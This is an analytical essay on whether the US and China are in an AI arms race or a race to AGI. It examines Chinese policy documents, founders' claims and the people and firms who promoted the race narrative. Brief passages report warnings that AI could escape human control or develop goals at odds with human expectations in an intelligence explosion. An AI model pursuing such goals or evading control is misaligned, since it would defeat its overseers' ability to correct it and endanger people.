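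These figures predate ChatGPT, the export controls and DeepSeek's R1. They show that the two-superpower picture was misleading in 2019 and 2020, by measures its supporters often used, but they can't show who is ahead in 2026. In a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) writes that the US and China still dominate AI development, but that other countries are investing in their own and a world of several competing powers may emerge.

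### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Critics who think Washington exaggerates China's strength often point to the 1950s. In the middle of that decade, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range bombers than the US. After Sputnik, they forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. Spy planes and satellites showed that neither gap existed. By the autumn of 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had no more than about 25 launchers, fewer than the US had.

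Many people gained from the mistake. The US Air Force, whose estimates were among the highest, got more bombers and missiles, manufacturers got the orders, and Kennedy got an election issue. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also gained, because his boasts about mass-produced missiles made a weak force look strong. None of this shows that the Americans were lying, and Soviet secrecy made honest mistakes easy.

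The mistaken belief that the United States was behind in a missile race helped to start a real one. Kennedy's government went on to build about a thousand Minuteman missiles even after it knew the United States was ahead, and by around 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up.

The analogy with Soviet missiles is weaker as evidence about China today. A photograph could settle whether a missile was on its launcher, but it can't show who leads in AI. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* says there are so many statistics that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". But outsiders can use Chinese models and compare them with American ones, which nobody could do with Soviet missiles. The claims also differ, since politicians in 1960 said that the US was falling behind, whereas Sacks and Anthropic said in 2026 that it was ahead by a matter of months.

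This history is also selective, because the US has underestimated rivals as well as overestimated them. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years earlier than American intelligence expected.

### Can the word be loose and the rivalry real?

Defenders of the race narrative can give up the term "arms race" without weakening their case much. Diehl and Lambach (2022) did roughly this when they wrote that AI competition is not a classic arms race but is "clearly discernible". Defenders can still point to what armies are doing with AI. According to He and Heeks, the US Defense Department's 2023 AI adoption strategy aimed at "decisive superiority on the battlefield", while the Chinese army was moving towards what it calls "intelligentized warfare".

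Military AI has also advanced since Scharre wrote. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper produced in cooperation with Austria's defence ministry, describes how the Pentagon's Maven system helped planners choose more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. Maven ran partly on Anthropic's Claude. Scharre excluded private investment from his calculations because most of it wasn't for weapons. That exclusion is harder to justify when the military and the public use the same model, because some of the money spent on chatbots then also buys military power.

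A country can use a lot of AI in war without being in an arms race. The US was fighting Iran, not responding to a Chinese build-up. Showing that the US and China are in an arms race would require evidence about how they react to each other.

The term fits better when people use it more narrowly. Haner and Garcia (2019), in *The Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*, apply it to autonomous weapons and list Russia, South Korea and the EU as leading competitors alongside the US and China. *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races* (2025), a collection of short articles, rejects the idea of one AI arms race but describes several overlapping contests in nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare. Yang's data and research budgets would not count as arms in any of these.

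AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, draws what may be the most useful distinction, between many people building AI very fast and a situation in which going fast is each one's best selfish move. Only the second would justify taking big risks on the grounds that rivals will never stop. Defence budgets and patent counts don't show which situation exists, because that depends on what a lead is worth, how likely a hurried project is to go wrong, and whether the other side would slow down if it could trust its rival to do the same.

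## Is China racing to build AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the governance of advanced AI, argues that China is not racing to build AGI. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he writes that the idea of the US and China racing to dominate the world through AI started out as a fiction and "in significant regards remains" one. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues quote the passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of what experts expect from the technology.

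He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. The strong form of the narrative comes almost entirely from the West, and people in China talk about AI competition differently in important respects. There is a race to AGI, but it is mostly among American companies. He adds that many of the people who warn about China benefit from doing so, but his argument about China does not depend on this.

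The "fiction" claim is narrower than it sounds. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its lead indefinitely and turn it into a lasting global advantage, which is close to Aschenbrenner's view of the technology. They disagree about China, but less than it seems. In a line that Amadori and colleagues also quote, Aschenbrenner discusses what would happen "if and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI". So in 2024 one of the best-known advocates of racing expected the Chinese Communist Party to join the race but didn't think it had started yet.

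Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, set out evidence in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), an article for The Wire China. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close. These advisers see current methods as a promising step towards it, but probably not enough on their own. China's top leaders haven't made AGI a national target, and it isn't clear that they want it. They do want to move the economy away from cheap exports, and they hope that widespread use of AI will help. In 2024 the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek released models that matched leading Western ones. Beijing responded by pushing adoption harder through its AI+ Initiative, where a government racing to AGI might have started a crash programme. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI.

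The comparison in the article's full title, "China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are", is uneven because most of the evidence about China concerns its government, while the evidence about the US concerns private firms. The US government might not be racing either. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe the Trump administration as fairly sceptical of AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also concludes that no race to AGI was under way. It recounts that a congressional commission asked in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, but that was advice to Congress. If the comparison includes private US companies, it has to include Chinese companies as well.

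Official priority, intention and capability are separate things. Official priority is what the Chinese government funds and tells its officials to do. Intention is what people are trying to achieve, including the goals of company founders and those that leaders express in private. Capability is what Chinese companies can build. In 2025, American companies intended to build AGI and had considerable capability, although their government wasn't running the project. The same could be true in China.

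### What Beijing's plans contain

The AI+ Initiative is China's most comprehensive plan for AI, and Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. (The article's author was writing a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh at the time, so the two aren't independent sources.) The initiative aims to get AI into every industry, mainly to help the economy and deal with demographic problems. The lack of any reference to AGI is weaker evidence than critics suggest, because a plan for applying AI, much like an earlier one for the internet, has little reason to discuss how to build more advanced systems.

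China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, is more useful because it covers the government's goals in general. It promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes the cautious wording to mean that Beijing hasn't committed to any approach. That seems right, but the phrase is also evidence against any claim that Chinese leaders have no interest in AGI. The plan is much firmer about "embodied AI", which means robots, self-driving cars and other machines that act in the physical world. It makes this a target industry, as the China specialist Kyle Chan writes in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

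The Chinese term for "general artificial intelligence", *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is ambiguous. It translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may just mean a versatile model. But the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence also uses the term, and its head, Zhu Songchun, is pursuing something much more ambitious than a versatile chatbot.

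China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Transformer contrasts this with the American habit of treating AI like a nuclear weapon. The contrast is real, but Chinese officials have good reason to take a technology like the steam engine seriously, because China's share of world manufacturing fell in the nineteenth century as other countries industrialized.

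Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Party has long judged technologies by how they could serve its economic, political or social goals over the next five years. He thinks AI+ closely matches how leaders imagined AI six years earlier. But he also told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that AI is now "far and away the technology they care the most about". Beijing can care intensely about AI without organising its policy around AGI, and the documents support that description well.

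### Does China lack the will or the chips?

Critics also look at what the government has done, not just what it has planned. Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to centralise computing power, which it says a serious state-led attempt at AGI by Silicon Valley's methods would require. This is good evidence against a national AGI project, but weak evidence about whether private companies are pursuing AGI, since OpenAI and Google are doing so without Washington having pooled their computing power.

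American spending on AI far exceeds Chinese spending. According to Chan, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced a combined $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Transformer compares the $2 billion or so that Zhipu raised from investors and its stock market listing with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. That comparison is a bit unfair because it sets a start-up against one of the world's richest companies and leaves out Alibaba, which also says it wants AGI. Amadori and colleagues mention an announcement of 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, for Chinese AI and robotics, but even that is far less than what the four American companies announced for 2026 alone.

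Low spending is stronger evidence of low capability than of low ambition. A company that puts all of a small budget into a project is more committed than one that puts in a tenth of a large budget. Measuring commitment would require knowing what share of their computing power Chinese companies use to train their most advanced models, and none of these critics gives that figure.

Kwan Yee Ng, who works on international governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, attributes the difference partly to China's resources. Its laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less money, so betting everything on ever-larger models would make little sense. China also has strong industry, plenty of data from particular sectors and many mid-level engineers, which suit a strategy of spreading AI widely. This is convincing, but it gives supporters of export controls a reply to the "no race" case. If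 China isn't racing to AGI because it can't get the chips, they can argue that the controls are working and that China would start racing if they were lifted.

Two facts suggest that preference matters as well. China's 2017 plan already covered schools, medicine and ageing, five years before the broad export controls. When Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, Beijing restricted imports to protect its own chip industry. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive writing for the Asia Society, cites remarks by the US commerce secretary suggesting that none had been sold months later. A government that expected AGI within a couple of years, and thought it would determine who ran the world, would hardly turn such chips away. It might do so if it expected a long contest in which depending on American suppliers would be dangerous.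 The restrictions are therefore strong evidence against a sprint to AGI, but they don't show that Beijing is unconcerned about who leads in 2035.

### Chinese founders who say they want AGI

However, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng, Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu and Zhipu's leadership have all said their companies are pursuing AGI. Chan treats Liang and Wu as exceptions. He thinks most Chinese developers are racing to make AI efficient, get people to adopt it and build it into physical products, and talk less about AGI as a turning point in history. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar, likewise sees little in China of the "epic, messianic narrative" that surrounds AGI in the US.

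Thompson, who interviewed a dozen experts in September 2026, writes that people are less certain than they used to be that China isn't "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced enough of AGI to devote serious money and computing power to it. He points to a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026, which showed Liang devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, both state AGI as a goal, and that other laboratories discuss recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps to build better AI, on earnings calls. Chorzempa calls himself an outlier on this, so his view isn't yet common among specialists.

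What founders tell investors isn't perfect evidence either. Saying "We are building AGI" helps raise money in Hangzhou as well as in San Francisco, so critics who discount the phrase when Altman uses it to ask for funds should also discount it a little when Liang does. Still, by the standard that makes OpenAI a competitor in a race to AGI, DeepSeek is one too. It has less money, but it can still be trying to win. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the race is between "predominantly" American companies is consistent with this, but the title of the Wire China article isn't.

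Building AGI and spreading AI through the economy may also be less distinct in China than critics assume. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both hold that true AGI needs a body. If they are right, a programme to fill factories with robots is also a step towards AGI, whatever its official purpose. Qian warns that the US and China each imagine AGI in the form that suits their own strengths, which makes it hard for either to recognise what the other is building. An American who looks for a giant cluster of chips might therefore miss China's work towards AGI.

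Chorzempa describes the Chinese laboratories as "fast followers" who expect to benefit from American work on hard problems such as security. This matters for the argument that the US can't slow down because China won't. A follower who copies the leader's methods will catch up quickly if the leader stops, but must then make new advances on its own and, in China's case, with fewer chips. If the US paused, it would probably lose most of its lead, which is already only a matter of months. Whether China would then pull far ahead is much less certain, and depends on how much of its recent progress is its own.

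### Official statements since July 2026

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026) reports that he promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system in 30 countries. He also announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries had just signed up to, and said that AI should be a symphony of cooperation instead of one country's solo. Two days later the state news agency published *China's policy-industry synergy powers AI for inclusive growth* (2026), which opens with a fruit grower near Wuhan whose harvest now goes to customers in a small self-driving van. He says his income has risen by at least 30 to 40%.

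Speeches to foreign guests and English-language articles advertise the image Beijing wants to project, and they would sound much the same if a secret AGI project were under way. They are also inconsistent about whether China is racing. Chen and Gu (2026) use the language of sporting competition in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an August article in the state-run Global Times, where they present Kimi K3 as the largest open model in the world and a member of the "China team".

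In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in an essay that AI could be an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026). Days earlier, American company heads had warned about AI escaping human control, and Beijing had dismissed what it called "fearmongering", according to a column in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Chen's job is to look for threats to the state, so his emphasis isn't surprising. But a leadership that fears what AI might do to its rule has a reason to control the technology tightly, which fits badly with letting companies rush ahead. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as concentrating on domestic uses of AI that they can monitor and steer.

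The most surprising statement came on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports Sheehan's view that no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger language about this danger. After this statement, it is hard to claim that the idea of superintelligence is foreign to official China. But some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and *Qiushi* didn't call for slowing down.

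If Beijing took superintelligence seriously, it might want to prevent an intelligence explosion or to control one. Sheehan told Thompson that American observers fit every new development into a story about AGI, while Chinese leaders look at new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". If so, their policy could change quite fast once the evidence changed.

Meanwhile, the companies have become bolder. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". He suspects that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, and warns that this could change quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) still judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The word "yet" leaves open the possibility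 that China will start racing, a qualification that would not have fit the more confident articles of 2025.

### How confident can anyone be?

Commenters on internet forums have long objected to the "no race" case. One calls China's talk of restraint sour grapes, arguing that a country far behind loses nothing by saying it only wants safe AI, and that if China were closer to AGI, its leaders would promise to bring it to the world. This is a fair objection to relying on speeches, but it is weaker against decisions that involve a sacrifice, such as turning away Nvidia's chips. The commenter's prediction has also been partly tested. Chinese models were much closer to the American ones in 2026 than in 2023, and Xi was still talking about weather warnings and training places.

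Another forum writer thinks the question is badly posed because "China" isn't one actor. Founders such as Liang dream of AGI, policymakers want practical results, and investors waver between the two. Graylin adds that the companies pursue different markets. ByteDance is competing for Chinese consumers, Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) gets over 60% of its revenue from installing models on companies' own premises, and MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue from customers abroad who pay to use its models. He says that the Chinese companies that gave away their models did so for business reasons (Alibaba to sell cloud services, DeepSeek to attract researchers), and that until January 2025 the government had little idea of what DeepSeek had achieved.

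If that is right, it counts against a secret state plan, at least one that involved DeepSeek at the time. Outsiders should also be humble, because the American government missed DeepSeek's progress too. Secrecy has probably increased since then. According to a Reuters report that Amadori and colleagues cite, Chinese authorities told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the US, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. This shows that Beijing considers their knowledge valuable, but it doesn't show what they are building.

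Graylin also accepts that the Chinese state can direct its companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake, and that it has recently pushed some laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. The lack of central direction today is therefore only weak evidence that there will be none in 2028. China already has competing laboratories with strong models and founders who want AGI, but it lacks enough chips and a decision by its leaders to pursue AGI. The leaders could decide quickly, but getting the chips would take years, so anyone who worries about a sudden Chinese sprint should probably watch chip production more closely than speeches.

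The Chinese army is working with DeepSeek's models, but this is evidence of adoption rather than a race to AGI, since an army doesn't need AGI to coordinate drones. Graylin argues that the military advantage may go to whoever can test, approve and deploy a usable system fastest. He cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old version of Claude for the operations in Iran because approval of newer models took so long. If he is right, a country that concentrates on using AI could become a more dangerous opponent than one that concentrates on inventing it, so the claim that China isn't racing to AGI is less reassuring than it sounds.

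### Competition without a finish line

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin concludes that the two countries are pursuing different goals. He compares their situation to the stag hunt, a standard example from game theory in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. The US, he says, is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself, while China is catching hares by putting ordinary AI into factories and hospitals. This puts the US in the worst position, because a hunter who chases the stag alone catches nothing. He wants both countries to focus on ordinary AI now and pursue superintelligence together later, once they know how to manage the risks.

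The stag hunt illustrates Graylin's view but doesn't support it. In a stag hunt, nobody can catch the stag alone, but people who believe in a decisive lead think that one country can succeed alone. A hunter who fails to catch the stag also gets nothing, whereas American companies earn money by selling their models along the way. Graylin also objects to describing the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does. He points out that rivals who meet repeatedly can reward cooperation and punish cheating, so both may gain by cooperating at first. This is true of many repeated games, but only if the players always expect another round, and a decisive lead would end the game. Graylin's case therefore depends on his separate reasons for doubting that such a lead exists, for instance that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four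 years. He has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, which gives him unusual knowledge of the country and perhaps a liking for open trade.

Colin Kahl, who led Pentagon policy under Biden, takes a middle position in *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. He has no doubt that the two countries are competing, but thinks it misleading to imagine a single finish line. In an earlier essay, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five AI races with China, including those to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations, to use it across the economy and to shape the technology that the rest of the world adopts. In the 2026 article, Kahl adds that an advantage in one area doesn't automatically carry over to the others.

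Kahl therefore expects what he calls an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity. American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10%, so the US should keep its lead in the most advanced services. Chinese companies could win customers worldwide with slightly worse but much cheaper models, and could do better at putting AI into machines and factories. Kahl notes that the difference between the two countries' best models is already marginal for drafting text or running a customer service chatbot. He concludes that the US has to prepare for a long competition while dealing with China about shared risks.

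Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, takes a similar position in a passage quoted by the Lowy Institute. He says there is no "shiny medal for first place" and that China might do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) is gloomier. He sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers, and little sign of an arms control agreement.

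Kahl's view has the advantage of not requiring knowledge of Chinese intentions. His forecast holds even if Liang wants AGI and Xi wants better factories. It also shows how little may follow from Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, even if that claim is correct. Ó hÉigeartaigh expects that people who find superintelligence far-fetched will still want their country to stay ahead in an important technology, and that this will seem to justify some of the same actions. Beijing could subsidise chips, guard its researchers and arm its drones without considering AGI at all.

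The weak point in Kahl's argument is the premise that a lead in one area won't spread to others. A runaway advantage of the kind Amodei fears could turn a lead in models into a lead in chips, robots and weapons. Events up to late 2026 favour Kahl, since Chinese companies stayed close behind with about a seventh of the computing power. But laboratories in both countries are now trying to automate their research. If that succeeds and computing power determines how fast research moves, the United States, with 70% of that power, could pull away, and Kahl's bipolar world might not last long.

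## Who built the narrative, and what did they gain?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that the idea of a race to superintelligence came almost entirely from "US-associated actors". In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he says that many of those promoting the idea stand to gain investments, looser rules and other forms of influence.

Two research projects name the people involved. In *When the Chips Are Down*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors trace how the technology industry used the race with China to ask for export controls, military partnerships and less regulation. One of the four based much of the Transformer article on that paper. Lis Siegel, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, studies how particular people, especially the former head of Google, Eric Schmidt, helped put AI at the centre of US-China rivalry. She gave a talk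 called *Hybrid Experts and the AI “Arms Race”* in February 2026 and explained her argument at length on the podcast Computer Says Maybe. The Transformer article is mostly about money and access, while Siegel is more interested in whom officials believe and why.

### Eric Schmidt's second career

Siegel wanted to predict which stories about AI would attract government money and attention and which would stay marginal. She compared stories from the past ten to twelve years and read material such as the minutes of a Pentagon advisory board. She found that a story tends to gain momentum when a "hybrid" figure takes it up, meaning someone who moves between business and public roles and has authority in both.

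Siegel's explanation is that officials have few independent experts to ask. A handful of companies hold most of the knowledge about advanced AI, and Washington also lacks people who know China well. When a famous technologist tells the government what AI is, what it will do and what a rival plans to do with it, the government is therefore badly placed to disagree. Siegel thinks this differs from ordinary corporate lobbying. Schmidt's success in business had made him an interpreter of the technology, and although he has venture capital interests, he wasn't running a frontier developer or speaking for one.

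*The Bridge Builder* (Northrop, 2022) describes how Schmidt, as Google's chief executive, wanted American internet companies to operate in China. Even after a major cyberattack on Google in 2009, he argued for staying, to "help China to be more open". In 2016 he became founding chairman of the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon on adopting commercial technology. Siegel thinks China's 2017 plan made Schmidt reconsider his low opinion of the country's prospects. By the end of 2017, he was warning forcefully in public that the US had to pay attention to China's progress in AI.

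Schmidt then chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence until it reported in 2021. Accounts of how it began differ. According to Siegel, Schmidt essentially suggested the commission, and the defence secretary, James Mattis, wrote a letter supporting it. Schmidt told the Hoover Institution in an interview that Congress had set it up and had "surprisingly" provided plenty of money and a staff. AI Today (2025) describes a call to Schmidt from Mac Thornberry, then chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. These accounts could all be true, since Schmidt could have proposed a commission that Congress then created and asked him to lead. But Siegel's account suggests that Schmidt built his own platform, while the friendlier ones suggest that the government sought him out.

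Schmidt used the position to campaign. Vanian (2020), in *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*, reports that he called for billions of dollars more for research. He and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wrote *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?* to "sound an alarm" over China's progress. They called AI a race that the US "can and must win", but also raised questions about the dangers of an unconstrained arms race.

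The commission's final report warned that the US would probably lose its lead to China within a decade if it did nothing. It asked for:

- more federal money for AI research;
- a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI;
- closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers;
- tighter export controls on equipment for making chips.

The government did some of what the commission wanted. Its export controls of October 2022 covered chip-making equipment as well as chips. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. That is 2.25 times as much, less than half the multiple the commission wanted. Such figures depend heavily on what counts as AI. The estimate Scharre used to argue against the term "arms race" put the Pentagon's AI research at $5 billion in 2020, several times Transformer's figure for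 2021.

Schmidt gained influence, and he kept it after the commission closed by funding a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project. It is less clear whether he gained money. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* recounts that in August 2023 he founded White Stork, a company developing AI attack drones for Ukraine, which gave him a financial interest in armies buying AI. But he founded it two years after the commission's report, and its drones were meant for a war against Russia. Neither Siegel nor Transformer connects the company to any contract resulting from the commission's advice. The evidence shows a conflict of interest and a suggestive sequence of events, but it does not show that he warned about China in order to sell drones.

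Some of Schmidt's other writing fits that theory badly. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he wrote that rivals "should explore limits on AI capabilities" and that the US should keep collaborating with China where their interests overlapped. He and Selina Xu later argued in the New York Times that Americans should stop obsessing over AGI. Henry Farrell discusses their article in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*. But Schmidt also used China as a reason not to regulate AI early. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, quotes him asking in December 2021, "Why don't we wait until something bad happens".

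### Would the narrative have appeared without him?

Siegel argues that people like Schmidt helped put AI at the centre of the rivalry between the two countries. AI was then a growing but fairly specialised field, and in her view it was not bound to take that place. She accepts that the race story would have existed without any one or two people, and that relations were already getting worse.

The obvious alternative is that China's 2017 plan and the existing rivalry were enough to create the narrative. The order of events supports this. The plan appeared in July 2017, and American media soon called it a "Sputnik moment". Schmidt's loudest warnings came towards the end of the year, after the alarm had begun. Transformer mentions another early example of this alarm, a sponsored article in The Atlantic from the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, which described the US as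 "at the precipice of another defining moment in history".

Siegel replies that the alarm depended on a poor reading of the plan. She describes the document as a "dreamy shopping list" with little detail on how to achieve any of it. Regional governments then competed for the central money attached to it. The most famous line, about becoming the world's primary centre for AI innovation, may also be less ambitious in the original. Chinese has no articles, so the phrase could mean *a* primary centre, though Siegel says translation isn't her speciality and doesn't insist on this reading. If she is right, the plan alone doesn't explain the reaction, because somebody had to interpret it as a bid for domination. That needn't have been Schmidt, since journalists, defence contractors and officials were all interpreting it that way too.

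The rivalry also had causes unrelated to him. In 2017 the first Trump administration withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement meant to let the US set rules for the region before China did. The same year, its National Security Strategy treated China's economic rise as an immediate military threat. The US then imposed tariffs and later passed a law barring federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms companies. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes this sequence as a change in the American theory of security that Biden later deepened. Work by He and Heeks likewise attributes talk of an "AI cold war" largely to state actors and policy pundits.

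The Huawei ban seems especially damaging to a strong version of the Schmidt thesis. In the same few years, Washington began treating telephone equipment as a matter of national security, and the influence of a famous technologist isn't needed to explain that. A government already worried about Chinese telecoms equipment would probably have started worrying about Chinese AI too, by the release of ChatGPT at the latest.

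Siegel's best reply is to compare the race with other stories about AI. Concern about AI ethics had grassroots support but no advocate like Schmidt, and it ended up as voluntary "responsible AI" initiatives. The idea that AI might wipe out humanity had a famous advocate in Elon Musk, who raised it at a meeting of American state governors in 2017. Siegel finds that this idea influenced the government most when people like Musk were promoting it.

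These comparisons don't isolate what a hybrid advocate adds. Musk gave his speech in 2017, yet the White House focused most on extreme risks under Biden, after ChatGPT had made the subject hard to ignore. The extreme-risk story then lost influence while Musk was as famous as ever. Siegel suspects that companies dropped it once they had products to sell and didn't want to frighten their customers. That is plausible, but it means a story also needs to suit powerful interests, and the story about beating China suited the Pentagon, Congress and much of the industry. With so many sponsors, it is hard to say how much difference any one of them made.

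Schmidt's influence on policy is easier to trace. His commission gave officials a list of specific proposals, and people who had worked on it later worked in government. Without the commission, the US might well have acted more slowly or chosen different measures. So he probably had a large influence on how officials responded to the race, but much less on their belief that there was one.

The narrower claim that AGI will give its first owner permanent dominance is more likely to have identifiable authors. It depends on particular beliefs about the technology and doesn't follow from tariffs or telecoms bans. A fairly small group of people in AI companies and think tanks held those beliefs before most officials had heard of them.

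### Palantir and Scale AI

Defence companies have the simplest interest in the narrative, because they sell to the government they are warning. In its 2019 report, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, flagged the "AI arms race" as an increasingly common framing. It later described the framing's loudest proponents as mostly people from the tech industry and the American defence establishment.

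Alex Karp, the head of the data and defence company Palantir, has argued that either the US will own AI or China and Russia will. "We have to dominate," he said. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the US, and that the country quickest to bring new technology into war-fighting would win. His spending comparison would be badly wrong if it covered all spending, since American companies far outspend Chinese ones, but he may have meant government or military spending. Both companies wanted a bigger Pentagon budget for AI, and both won large contracts. Transformer reports that Palantir's is worth up to $10 billion and that Scale received a $249 million deal in 2022.

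These companies clearly benefited from military spending on AI, but Transformer's evidence doesn't show how much of that benefit came from their warnings. "Up to $10 billion" is a ceiling on what the government can order, so the Pentagon may spend much less. Transformer also gives no date for Wang's testimony, so it's unclear whether he testified before or after Scale got its contract. And the Pentagon was making the same argument as the companies. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, called on technology companies to work with the military and warned about China's ambitions. A Pentagon that already believed this would have bought AI even without the companies' warnings, and Palantir and Scale were selling it.

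The warnings could enlarge the whole market. If Congress votes for a larger AI budget, a supplier that can expect a share gains, even if nothing its chief executive said in Congress won it a particular contract. Siegel also describes technology companies persuading defence officials that the companies understand the military's problems better than the military does, and then advising the officials on what to buy and which rules should apply to the purchase. A company in that position can help define the threat and sell the response. This account of how companies profit from the narrative is more convincing than one in which they directly exchange warnings for contracts, but it is harder to prove.

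Personal ties became closer under Trump. Michael Kratsios, one of his senior appointees on AI, had been a managing director at Scale. David Sacks had invested in Palantir, and Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, was an adviser to Karp. Karp also gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman, Nvidia and several other large technology companies. These donations were a small part of the record $239 million the fund raised. The ties and donations are good evidence that the companies had access to the government, but little evidence of whether Karp and Wang believed what they were saying.

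There is some evidence of cynicism in Washington generally. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" that attaching the word China to anything could get it done. Siegel has heard people say they will invoke China in Congress because "it gets the people going". But neither names anyone, so their remarks can't establish what motivated Palantir or Scale.

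### Altman's "AGI Manhattan Project"

The OpenAI case comes closest to showing intent. According to a New Yorker report summarised by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials as early as 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

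Altman gave the warning and asked for money at the same time, and the money was for him. His claim was almost certainly false. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of such a project in China eight years later, when Chinese AI was far more advanced. This doesn't prove that Altman was lying. One official inferred his motive from what he said, not from an admission or a private document.

Altman might have believed the claim. Siegel recounts that some people in 2017 thought China's new plan committed the country to AGI. Citing the researcher Carson Elmgren, she traces this to a mistranslation of a term that probably referred to general-purpose models. The term appeared deep in a passage on basic research, where a government would be unlikely to announce a national crash programme. Altman could have made the same mistake honestly, although the passage gave him little basis for claiming a Manhattan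 Project. If he had nothing better to go on, he was at least careless with a very serious claim.

OpenAI's earlier history can support either view. Siegel points to emails between Altman and Musk from around the company's founding, which she thinks express a real fear of powerful AI and a determination to keep Google from controlling it. The argument was already that AI is dangerous and so the right people must build it first, but the rival then was Google. A critic could conclude that China later became a convenient replacement. It is just as possible that Altman sincerely feared anyone else getting there first.

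The 2017 pitch doesn't seem to have worked. Transformer doesn't report that OpenAI got billions from the government as a result, and the company raised its money elsewhere. This is the reverse of the Palantir case, because there is some evidence that Altman used the story to seek money but none that the officials who heard it gave him any.

### An essay and a hedge fund

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing power and energy supply. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund of the same name. When the publication Transformer described the fund, it reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy companies, chips and data centres, which would receive much of the spending he called for.

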